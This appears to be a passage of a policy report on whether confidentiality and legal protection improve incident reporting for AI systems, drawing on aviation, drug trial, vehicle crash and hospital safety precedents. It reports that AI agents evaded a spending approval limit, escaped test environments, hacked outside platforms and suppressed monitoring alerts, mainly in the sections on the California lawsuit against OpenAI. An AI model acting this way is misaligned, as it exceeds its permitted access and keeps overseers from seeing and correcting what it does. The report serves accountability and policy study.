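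The Ninth Circuit may soon give more direct guidance. xAI, which develops the Grok models, is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A district judge refused to block the law. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California argues on appeal that the law serves an important governmental interest in transparency. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later.

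### Confidential business records in government files

If a journalist asks a federal agency for a developer's evaluation report, the agency may be able to withhold it under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential". The second category matters more here because it covers far more than trade secrets.

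In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court further broadened the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food-stamp payments. Lower courts ordered the department to release the data because the stores had not shown that disclosure would cause them "substantial competitive harm", a test courts had used since 1974. The Supreme Court found no such test in the statute. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether that assurance is necessary.

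The Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog. Justice Breyer dissented in part and would still have required a company to show some harm.

Under this ruling, the agency could withhold the whole evaluation report, including the items with weak trade secret claims. The developer would say that it never releases such reports, and the agency would say that it promised confidentiality. Neither would have to show that news of a failed spending check would help a competitor. A 2016 amendment to the Act allows agencies to withhold records only if they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, but courts have not settled how much they must show here.

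The exemption lets an agency withhold information but does not give the company a right to keep it secret. Congress could also write a separate rule for AI safety records and have the parts customers need published. State exemptions, such as California's, follow their own laws.

### What happened when Europe published clinical trial reports

Drug companies made much the same case for secrecy that AI developers make now. Their reports on clinical trials cost a great deal to produce, describe research methods and reveal disappointing results. In 2013 two companies, AbbVie and InterMune, sued to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing their trial reports.

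The agency went further and began publishing reports on its own initiative in October 2016. For each new medicine, the company prepares a public version and has to justify each passage it wants to black out as commercially confidential. The agency then decides whether to allow it. In the first year, the agency published about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. It accepted roughly a quarter of the commercial redactions that companies requested, and about 0.01% of the published pages contained a commercial redaction.

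Companies kept challenging releases in court. In January 2020 the EU's highest court rejected appeals by PTC Therapeutics and by MSD's animal health business. It held that trial reports carry no general presumption of confidentiality, so a company has to explain how releasing a particular passage would harm it.

Before publication, the companies had to prepare redacted copies and remove details that might identify patients. Publication also let rivals study how the companies had designed their trials, and it took up a lot of the agency's staff time. In 2018 the agency suspended most publication while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and it resumed only in 2023.

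The larger losses that companies feared are hard to find. Firms kept seeking approval in Europe, although they could hardly abandon such a large market. Patents still protected their drugs, and EU law stopped competitors from relying on the original company's data for eight years. The agency's terms also barred anyone from using the published reports to win approval for a competing product.

Outside analysis of full trial reports had already proved useful with Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had stockpiled at great expense. Its maker, Roche, released the reports after years of pressure. In 2014 researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. This made Roche's drug look less impressive, but any buyer would want the company to accept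 that.

AI developers can reasonably object that they lack the same protection. A medicines regulator can stop a rival from using published data because the rival needs the regulator's approval. Nobody could stop an AI company from quietly using a published elicitation method. The European example therefore supports publishing test findings, with an official checking the redactions, more than publishing every method. The agency has also not routinely published individual patient records, which are the closest equivalent to raw transcripts.

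### What happened when US regulators demanded crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gave companies far more control over redaction. Since June 2021, it has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The requirement covers cars that drive themselves and cars that steer and control their speed while a human supervises. At first, companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them and send an update ten days later.

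NHTSA published the data but let companies claim confidentiality for three entries: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla routinely withheld all three, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, left many of its accounts public. A reader could see where a Tesla had crashed and how badly people were hurt, but usually not what the system had been doing.

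The public files carried only a notice that the missing text "may contain" confidential business information, so readers could not tell whether anyone had checked. After The Washington Post sued for the withheld entries, Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its system worked. That may be true, but car buyers would want to know the same thing. Under *Argus Leader*, Tesla's own practice of keeping the information private counts heavily in its favour, regardless of how much buyers would gain from seeing it.

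The order did impose real costs on companies:

- **Unfair comparisons.** The first release, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and 273 of them were Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically. A manufacturer that learned of fewer crashes looked safer.
- **Investigations.** In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.
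- **Penalties for incomplete reports.** In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and Cruise's first reports under the order left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000.

The first of these problems is the companies' best argument. NHTSA could have reduced it by also collecting the miles driven with each system switched on. The investigation is what a safety regulator is supposed to do with crash reports, and Cruise could have avoided its penalties by reporting fully.

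Disclosure did not stop the business from growing. Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025, and it has used its crash record to argue that its cars are safer than human drivers. This doesn't prove the order was harmless, since a smaller company might have struggled more with the paperwork.

In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order. From June, companies had five days to report the most serious crashes. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed, and they had to report minor crashes of self-driving cars only if the damage reached $1,000. The longer deadline seems sensible, because a company rarely understands a crash after one day. Dropping the tow-away crashes reduced paperwork but left researchers with less information about systems that millions of people use, and companies could still withhold the written account of a crash.

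A similar rule for AI agents would have to make developers disclose that account. If the purchasing agent's developer could withhold the model version and the description of what happened, other customers would learn only that an agent had cost someone $18,000. The developer could disclose both and still keep its test questions and elicitation method confidential.

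## Does confidentiality bring in more and better reports?

The best evidence that legal protection brings in more reports comes from aviation. More of it is about sparing reporters a penalty (immunity) than about keeping outsiders from reading their reports (confidentiality). Most reforms introduced both at once.

More reports would not necessarily mean better reports or fewer accidents. The evidence for some of these three effects is much stronger than for others, though supporters of confidential reporting often treat them as one.

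### The American near-collision study

On 1 January 1968 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, began a one-year study of near-collisions in the air. The study depended on the "full and frank cooperation" of the people involved, according to the agency's official chronology, as quoted in the blog post *FAA History Lesson* (2008). The FAA therefore promised not to punish anyone involved in a near miss that someone had voluntarily reported. It extended the programme that December. The immunity ended on 31 December 1971, according to the chronology entry quoted in an earlier post on the same blog, *FAA History Lesson* (2007).

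Granting immunity and then withdrawing it creates a natural experiment. If reports had jumped in 1968 and dropped in 1972, steady growth in air traffic could not explain both changes. A proper test needs counts for 1967, the four protected years and 1972, all using the same definition and collection method, because a single year's total is much weaker evidence.

The FAA's *Near midair collision report of 1968* (1969) lists 2,230 reported near-collisions for the first year, about half of which the agency classed as hazardous. For comparison, GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 2,610 reports to the FAA from 1986 to 1988, or about 870 a year.

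The higher figure under immunity fits the theory, but the comparison can't separate the effect of immunity from other causes. By the 1980s, the FAA had tightened its control of busy airspace, and pilots could report to NASA instead. The 1968 study had also asked people for reports, which can raise a count even without immunity.

### Denmark before and after 2001

In 1997, before Denmark's reform, the country's freedom of information law forced its aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director at the regulator. Airlines and other operators complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996.

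This is probably the most direct evidence that confidentiality matters, because the main change was who could read the reports. But the comparison covers only two years, and the figures come from a regulator that wanted a new law. Pilots may also have feared that prosecutors would read the disclosed reports, so fear of punishment could explain part of the fall.

The new law, which took effect in August 2001, made reporting compulsory, made it illegal for officials to disclose reports, and protected people from prosecution based on their own reports. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that a controller had to report within 72 hours to get immunity, and that the immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. A controller who failed to report could be fined.

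Reports from air traffic controllers rose from 15 in the year before to 980 in the first year after, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group. People often cite this increase, but the group's figures for losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, show a much smaller rise.

| What people reported | Before the reform | After the reform | Change |
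|---|---|---|---|
| All air traffic control events | 15 in a year | 980 in the first year | About 65 times as many |
| Losses of separation | 15 in a year | 40–50 in the first year | About three times as many |
| Operational events on flights | Reports under the older voluntary system | Reports under the new system | Up by more than 75% |

The first two rows start from the same figure, so all the old reports seem to have concerned losses of separation. The new system also collected reports of equipment failures and small departures from procedure, so the 65-fold increase comes from comparing a narrow category with a much wider one. A threefold increase is the fairer estimate for controllers. The figure for flights comes from *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which the Danish government presented at an international conference.

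Even the threefold increase had causes other than confidentiality. Controllers now had a legal duty to report and electronic forms for doing so. They were also briefed extensively, and a new investigation department told them what it had found. During the briefings they raised worries about confidentiality and punishment, so legal protection probably helped. The totals don't show how many reports Denmark would have received with only the duty and the better forms.

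The increase lasted. By March 2007 the regulator had received 20,722 reports, an average of about 3,700 a year. A publicity campaign alone is unlikely to have kept reporting that high for more than five years.

A Dutch case also suggests that a trial can discourage reporting even if nobody goes to prison. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport after seeing another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic agency, claimed that reports then fell by 50%, according to Moxon, a journalist at FlightGlobal. Eurocontrol was campaigning against such prosecutions, so its choice of example was not neutral.

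New Zealand's experience suggests that individuals may care more about immunity than about confidentiality. Its aviation regulator required reports and offered to remove the reporter's identity, but GAIN Working Group E says people rarely asked for this. The regulator still thought many people hesitated to report because the law treated ordinary carelessness as an offence.

### Why a rising count is ambiguous

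The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, so a rise in reports can come from an increase in either. Suppose an airline had 100 near misses last year and its crews reported 10 of them. If they file 40 reports this year, they may have reported 40 out of 100 near misses, which would be good news, or there may have been 400 near misses, of which they again reported one in ten.

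ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety, now receives about 11,000 reports a month, compared with about 400 in its early years. Confidentiality alone can't explain the growth, because ASRS has promised it throughout. Air traffic has grown, reports are easier to file online than by post, and many airlines now send NASA copies of reports that their staff file internally.

Reports can also rise and fall quickly without any change in the rules. GAO found that reported near-collisions involving commercial airlines increased substantially in 1987 and declined in 1988. Publicity about the August 1986 collision between an airliner and a small plane over Cerritos, California, may have made crews more willing to report. Near-collisions themselves may also have become more common in 1987. It isn't possible to tell from the reports alone which explanation is right.

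Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for events without waiting for reports. NASA tried this by interviewing about 25,000 pilots, whom it promised anonymity. According to an Associated Press story relayed by SmarterTravel, the survey found near-collisions "far more frequently than previously recognized". The result suggests that voluntary reports miss many events. It does not show that anonymity made the difference, because the interviewers also asked pilots who would never have filed a report. A National Research Council panel criticised the survey's methods and data in 2009, so the survey's estimates are too uncertain to treat as a true count.

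### Systems that protect reporters and still miss most events

Doctors face little risk in telling a regulator that a drug may have harmed a patient, but they still report very few cases. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these spontaneous reports with side effects found in other ways, such as close monitoring of patients. Median under-reporting was 94%, so in a typical study the reporting system received reports of about six of every 100 cases. In the middle half of the studies, under-reporting ranged from 82% to 98%.

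That review did not test confidentiality, and under-reporting might be even worse without it. But the review shows that removing the fear of punishment leaves other obstacles to reporting. A busy doctor may not suspect that the drug caused the problem, may think the side effect is already well known, or may not want to fill in a form.

Hospitals have a similar problem with their internal reporting systems. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that these systems captured only 14% of the harm that Medicare patients experienced in hospital. Hospital administrators said that staff had not recognised most of the missed events as something to report. Promising confidentiality does not address that, but clearer definitions and automatic searches of patient records might.

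Companies made little use of one of the strongest confidentiality protections in US law, which covers critical infrastructure information. The programme offering it had received only around 290 submissions from all industries by January 2006, about two years after it opened. Congress's auditors reported that the government still had to specify what information it needed, explain how it would use it, assure companies about who would see it and show them some benefit. The figure is old, but it suggests legal protection is not enough if companies see no point in reporting.

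Legal duties also fail if nobody checks compliance. California agencies must report their "high-risk" automated decision systems to the state's technology department each year. Johnson (2026), in *California admits using high-risk AI*, writes that they reported none in 2025 and six a year later, including systems they had failed to report the first time.

### Better reports and fewer accidents

There is less evidence that protection improves the quality of reports. *Reporting culture*, a page from Finland's transport regulator Traficom, describes a common pattern in which people first report other people's mistakes, and report their own organisation's errors only once staff there can admit honest mistakes without punishment. This account is plausible and the regulator has relevant experience, but the page doesn't measure how much protection improves reports.

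The share of reports that describe the reporter's own mistake could help show whether confidentiality improves reporting. A useful report from an AI developer would describe a failed safeguard or a delayed repair as well as the model's strange behaviour. One report admitting that a tester had already found the fault would be more useful than many reports of unusual outputs.

Confidentiality can also make a report harder to investigate. Britain's aviation regulator accepted confidential reports but warned that the secrecy might hinder its inquiries. Another risk is that employees leave out or misrepresent important details, and Alaska Airlines withdrew protection from those who did. An AI safe harbour could likewise protect only reports that match the developer's logs.

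The Danish reports did help officials find a specific danger. They revealed many cases in which aircraft might have entered a runway without permission, and the regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. The regulator's analysis traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Reported runway incursions involving private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

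The campaign may have made people report more at first and then make fewer mistakes. A general loss of interest in reporting probably didn't cause the fall, since the regulator was still receiving plenty of reports overall. But the figures cover one type of event in a small country, with no comparison group, and they count reports rather than the events themselves. They support the idea that reports can help officials fix a hazard, but they don't show that confidentiality reduced accidents.

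Safety can also improve without better reporting. An independent study for Eurocontrol, described by FlightGlobal, found that European air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. Some of the measured improvement was in compliance with safety rules, so this does not prove that flights had become safer. Lofquist, drawing on a three-year study of Norway's air traffic provider, warns that incident and accident counts are a poor measure of safety in organisations where serious failures are rare. A year with few recorded incidents may mean that everything is working or that nobody has noticed safety getting worse.

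There is therefore moderately good evidence that protection can increase the number of reports, at least from individuals who fear punishment. The evidence that it improves their quality is mostly experience and plausible reasoning. Reports have clearly led to useful repairs, but no study cited here isolates the effect of confidentiality on accidents.

### Companies have more to lose than a fine

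*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats confidentiality as a way to encourage AI reports and gives ASRS as its example. But ASRS reports come mostly from individuals, and an AI developer, unlike a pilot, also has to think about lawsuits, customers and its share price.

Suppose the developer of the medical supplier's purchasing agent is deciding whether to report that the agent splits orders. The developer estimates that reporting carries a 2% chance of a $500,000 fine and a 10% chance that customers will learn of the report and withdraw $5 million of business. The expected cost is $10,000 from the fine and $500,000 from lost business. A reliable promise of secrecy could therefore affect the decision far more than waiving the fine would.

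So confidentiality may matter more to AI companies than it did to New Zealand's pilots. It would also be harder to provide, because the customers who need a warning are the people the company most wants to hide the report from. Even with perfect confidentiality, companies would still have some reason not to file a report, because it takes staff time and may prompt questions.

The chance that someone else will reveal an event also affects whether people report it. Under the Danish system, if a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps immunity only by reporting it as well. Controllers therefore have a strong reason to report anything a pilot may have seen. A developer that holds the only log of a near miss has much less reason to come forward. Letting customers and bystanders file reports could give the developer more reason, because the wholesaler's clerk might report the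 duplicate orders first.

Engineers at AI companies are more like the Danish controllers, in that they may know about a fault and fear blame for it. Protecting them from dismissal could well bring in more internal reports. But if the company's lawyers then decide what to send to the government, the government may receive few additional reports. To hear from engineers, it would have to let them report to it directly.

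Confidentiality also can't help a developer report something it hasn't noticed. In the case of the false police tip, better searches of Anthropic's logs would have helped far more than a promise of confidentiality.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly described several serious incidents even though no US law protected them from lawsuits, so protection isn't always necessary. But other organisations had been affected, and Hugging Face had already announced its breach. Companies can much more easily keep quiet about near misses that left no trace outside the company, and the 2026 disclosures don't show whether they would report those without protection.

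### No public counts yet

Nobody can yet compare these predictions with official AI figures. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for reports under SB 53. The first annual summary is not due until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The European Commission's AI Office has not published a count of reports either.

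A low number of reported incidents from California would be hard to interpret because officials thought that even the Hugging Face breach did not clearly meet the law's threshold. The Governor of California's November press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If the annual report lists none of them, the most likely reason will be the law's narrow definition of an incident, so their absence would not show that confidentiality had failed or that nothing had gone wrong.

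The same press release includes a proposal to expand incident reporting. If California widens its definition of an incident and strengthens legal protection in the same month, it will repeat Denmark's problem of not knowing which change brought in the extra reports.

The federal government may already be missing a chance to learn how limiting penalties affects reporting. Its voluntary channels had been open for only about a month when the task force reportedly advised such limits, and a month of reports is too short a baseline for a useful comparison.

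### A test that could settle it

Officials could introduce a safe harbour in stages and compare the reports with the logs. There are too few frontier developers for a reliable experiment on them alone, but thousands of businesses use AI agents. Officials could recruit several hundred of these businesses, including the medical supplier, and choose at random which get protection first.

All the businesses would keep the same logs for the same period. Outside auditors would search random samples of the logs from both groups for an agreed type of near miss, such as an agent that gets round an approval limit but causes no loss. The auditors would not pass their findings to enforcement agencies. If they did, businesses might report because they feared the audit, and the test would be a poor measure of the effect of protection.

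Suppose each group starts with 100 near misses in its sampled logs and reports 10 of them. Six months after the first group gets protection, the figures are:

| Group | Near misses in the logs | Of these, reported | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| Still waiting | 150 | 18 | 12% |

The protected group's share has risen by 30 percentage points and the waiting group's by two, so protection appears to have added about 28 points. The waiting group filed 80% more reports than before, mainly because its agents had more near misses, and was hardly any more candid. Without the logs, officials could have mistaken that increase for a success.

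The businesses could be divided further into four groups that receive only confidentiality, only immunity, both or neither. This would separate the effects of confidentiality and immunity, which Denmark's reform combined. To assess report quality, analysts who did not know which group a report came from could check whether it included the model version, matched the log and disclosed the reporter's own mistakes. To assess safety, auditors could track harmful incidents per million tasks over the following year or two.

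If the protected businesses reported no larger a share of their near misses than the others, that would seriously weaken the main argument for confidentiality. If they reported far more but their reports were vague, officials would need stricter rules on content. If they sent more reports, and more useful ones, but harm did not fall, officials should find out whether anyone was acting on them. A positive result would apply most directly to businesses that use agents. Frontier developers have more to lose from publicity, so officials would still need to check those developers' reports against their logs.

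## Would protection keep evidence from courts and the public?

The engineer's admission that a tester had already seen the agent split orders could help other developers prevent the same failure. The medical supplier's lawyer could also use it to show that the developer knew about the fault when it sold the agent. Hoefer sees incident records as a way for courts to tell foreseeable failures from new ones, and a judge can hardly do that without evidence of what the developer knew beforehand.

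Stronger protection would hide more of this evidence. People who call a report "confidential" may mean any of four legal rules.

| Strength of protection | What it stops | What it leaves open | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public records requests | A journalist or rival asking the government for its copy | Subpoenas, lawsuits and prosecutions | Incident reports under California's SB 53 |
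| Bar on regulatory penalties | A regulator fining the company or suspending its licence | Lawsuits by customers and victims | The FAA's waiver for pilots who report to NASA |
| Bar on use in civil suits | A plaintiff putting the report before the court | Reading the report for leads; criminal cases | Accident reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) |
| Privilege over the document | Anyone demanding the document in a lawsuit | Proving the same facts with other evidence | Hospitals' patient safety reports |

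A legislature can combine these rules and write each one broadly or narrowly. For example, a bar on penalties may cover only penalties based on the report, or it may cover penalties for the event itself. Under Representative Moran's bill, a regulator could still fine the developer after proving the overspending from other evidence. The FAA's waiver is broader and spares a pilot the penalty even if the FAA heard about the violation from someone else. Under either version, the supplier could still sue for its $18,000.

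### A document and the facts in it

Protecting a document need not protect the facts in it. The Supreme Court explained why in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a case about conversations between a company's employees and its lawyers. An employee can refuse to reveal what they told the lawyer, but cannot refuse to reveal a fact merely because they told it to the lawyer.

If a law gave the engineer's after-action report the same kind of privilege, the supplier's lawyer could still question the engineer under oath about when anyone first saw the agent split an order. The lawyer could also demand the tester's write-up, the messages about the delayed repair and the agent's log, because all of these existed before the engineer started writing. The developer could not withhold the tester's warning by repeating it in a protected document.

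This works better for a state government than for a small business. The report would give the supplier's lawyer a full account of the incident in five pages. Without the report, the lawyer has to guess that a tester was involved, find that person and pay for sworn interviews, which could easily cost more than $18,000. By then the developer may have deleted the log on its normal schedule, and the engineer's explanation of why the spending check failed may exist only in the report. A privilege therefore does much more damage in a country that does not make developers keep their logs.

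### How aviation separates facts from conclusions

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report in civil suits for damages over that accident. That report contains the board's conclusions, including the probable cause. The investigator's factual report is a separate document, and the board's federal rules, *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014), confirm that no statute stops a court from admitting it.

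Investigators can also testify about what they saw, if nobody else can reasonably supply the information. They do this in sworn interviews or written answers, never in the courtroom. They may not give opinions, so an injured passenger who wants an expert to explain the cause has to hire one.

Lawyers cannot get around the rule by calling a passage in the board's report factual. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case, *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, in which one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible. The judge still threw out the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

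This rule is a weak precedent for AI companies. The board says it wants to stay impartial, save its staff's time and avoid undue influence on lawsuits, and it does not mention making airlines more candid. The rule also covers only the board's report, so a plaintiff can still demand the airline's maintenance records and internal messages. Under a similar rule, the conclusions, findings and recommendations of the US Chemical Safety Board cannot be used in damages suits (CSB, 2014). Both examples support keeping an AI safety body's conclusions out of court, but they give little support to shielding what a developer wrote about its own failure.

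The rules for cockpit recordings are a more useful model for AI. A judge can let a party obtain a recording if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial and the recording is needed for one. The judge must then limit its use to that case and keep it under seal. Courts could handle an agent's reasoning text the same way, so that a plaintiff could read it without the developer's rivals learning how the agent works.

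### The fight over hospital safety reports

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 goes further than the NTSB rule because it protects what an organisation writes about its own mistakes. Congress passed it after a 1999 report estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals.

Under the Act, a hospital collects information about errors in an internal system and sends it to a certified patient safety organisation, which analyses it and advises the hospital. Material that the hospital develops for this purpose and reports is privileged as "patient safety work product", so patients generally cannot obtain it in a lawsuit. The privilege does not cover medical records, other original records, or anything that exists separately from the reporting system, even if the hospital sends a copy to the safety organisation. A criminal court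 can obtain privileged material if a judge reads it in private and finds that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

A year earlier, by contrast, more than 80% of Florida voters had approved a constitutional amendment giving patients access to hospital records about any "adverse medical incident", including errors that could have caused injury but did not.

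The two laws came into conflict after Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury, which her family blamed on negligence at Southern Baptist Hospital in Jacksonville. Her brother sued and asked for the hospital's records of adverse incidents, including those involving other patients. The hospital handed over the reports that Florida required it to file and two internal reports about Charles. It withheld its other internal reports because staff had entered them in the protected system.

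- The trial judge ordered the hospital to produce them, on the ground that the privilege did not cover reports the hospital also kept for another purpose, such as complying with state law.
- The appeals court reversed that order, because the reports were in the protected system and existed nowhere else.
- Florida's Supreme Court sided with the family in January 2017. It ruled even though the two sides had asked to drop the case the day before the hearing.

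In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*, Pariente (2017) wrote for the court that a hospital cannot shield a record by choosing where to store it. The court also relied on Florida's requirement that hospitals create and keep these records. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether a state could override Congress's definition in this way. The Court declined to hear the case that October, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*, so the question remains open nationally.

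In *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery*, an American Medical Association article, Parks warns that hospitals and physicians may share less if their reports can be disclosed in malpractice cases.

Later rulings have favoured hospitals, sometimes in disputes that had little to do with medical error. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Hospital’s Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery* (2023) describes a visitor who fell at a hospital and could not obtain its report on the fall. In another case, a doctor suing the hospital group BayCare for employment discrimination asked for its quality files and referral logs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to produce them because it had not shown that it kept them solely to report to a safety organisation. In 2024 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, found no support for that test in the Act. The trial judge then read the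 files privately and held that the privilege covered them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data* (2024).

So a privilege meant to help hospitals learn from medical errors has also kept evidence from someone who fell and someone who lost a job. An AI law could limit this by naming the failures its privilege covers. Including the word "solely", as Moran's bill does, would also help, because a developer would then struggle to make the argument that worked for BayCare.

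The *Charles* ruling also suggests a way to combine privilege with a duty to keep records. A legislature could require developers to keep logs, test results and a basic factual account of each incident, and leave all of these open to courts. Anything else a developer volunteered to a safety body, such as its engineers' views on what they should have done differently, would be privileged. The medical supplier's lawyer would get the log and the tester's finding, but not the engineer's reflections on the delay.

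### California's suit against OpenAI

A government may want these records to investigate an incident, as in California's case over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, OpenAI had by then notified 100 outside organisations that its models had got past their security controls or otherwise affected their websites or services.

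California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so the case need not depend on whether the break-in met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and pay penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from those practices.

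Much of the complaint is about what OpenAI knew. Bonta alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. Internal messages, alerts and after-action reports could prove or disprove these allegations. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office.

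The state's account of the subpoenas is very different. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. If the allegation is true, OpenAI held back most of the evidence without any special privilege for safety reports. Such a privilege would have given it another ground for refusing and perhaps led to years of argument over individual documents, as in Florida.

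The table shows which records California could have obtained and used under each strength of protection. It assumes that the protection was in force in July 2026 and bound the state, and that OpenAI had sent a candid report to a safety body. The entries are analysis, and no court has ruled on any of them.

| Record | Public records exemption | Bar on penalties | Bar on use in civil suits | Privilege |
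|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts and system logs | Available | Available | Available | Available, if the law leaves out original records |
| Staff messages and alerts from before the attack | Available | Available | Available | Available |
| Internal after-action report | Available | Available | Available, unless the bar covers preparatory work | Withheld if staff wrote it for the safety body; open to dispute if it also guided repairs |
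| Report to the safety body | Available by subpoena | Available, but not as a basis for penalties | The state could read it but not use it in court | Withheld |

The public records exemption would have made almost no difference to the lawsuit, though journalists would have had to wait for documents to come out in court. A bar on penalties would have removed one of the state's remedies but might have left the judge free to order safety changes, which matter more for preventing another attack.

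The effect of a civil-suit bar would depend heavily on its wording. The NTSB rule applies to suits for damages, and California is asking for an injunction and penalties. A bar with the same wording might therefore have stopped Hugging Face from using the report in a claim for its losses but still let California use it.

Privilege would have withheld the most evidence, but the state could still have tried to prove its case from the logs and earlier messages. A privilege that covered everything a company sends to the safety body would have been dangerous, because OpenAI could have submitted all its transcripts and refused to give them to anyone else. The Patient Safety Act prevents this by excluding original records from its privilege, and an AI law would need the same exclusion.

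Protection could also keep information from the public. The complaint revealed that OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI had given that number only in a report protected by Moran's bill, California could not have used it in the suit, and the public might never have seen it.

The suit also provides some evidence for the companies' side. Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including one in October that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and another in November that more capable models are harder to supervise. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advice to clients that the law firm WilmerHale published the day after Bonta sued, tells AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to review how they retain documents. The advice is sensible and does not suggest destroying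 anything, but a cautious company might respond by writing less down.

### Employees as another route to the facts

An employee who has read the logs can tell the authorities what is in them even if the company's report is privileged. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, explains that California protects some of these employees from retaliation more than others.

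Any employee is protected when reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident or a misleading statement about its safety practices. Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents can also report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month, and update the company's board every quarter.

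This leaves large gaps:

- **Contractors and outside evaluators.** They have no protection under SB 53, although developers often hire them for red-teaming. New York's existing whistleblower law is broader and covers contractors.
- **Smaller dangers.** A danger that breaks no law counts only if it meets SB 53's very high threshold for a catastrophe. An engineer who warned about the $18,000 of surgical gloves would probably have no protection.
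- **Disclosures outside the approved channels.** The list does not include newspapers or independent testers such as METR. One of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed was its contact with METR, and SB 53 would not clearly have protected that person for sharing information there.

SB 53's narrow definition of an incident also gives employees fewer grounds for complaint, because a company breaks no law by keeping quiet about an event it doesn't have to report.

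The San Francisco Public Press found that earlier drafts of the bill covered contractors and board members, but that lawmakers removed both groups in early September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the outlet that the aim was to protect the public without exposing companies' trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets might justify limits on whom people can tell, but it is a poor reason to leave contractors unprotected when they go to the Attorney General, who can keep a trade secret.

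The penalty for retaliation is also small for such large companies. California can fine a developer up to $10,000 for each violation. An employee can sue for damages as well, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

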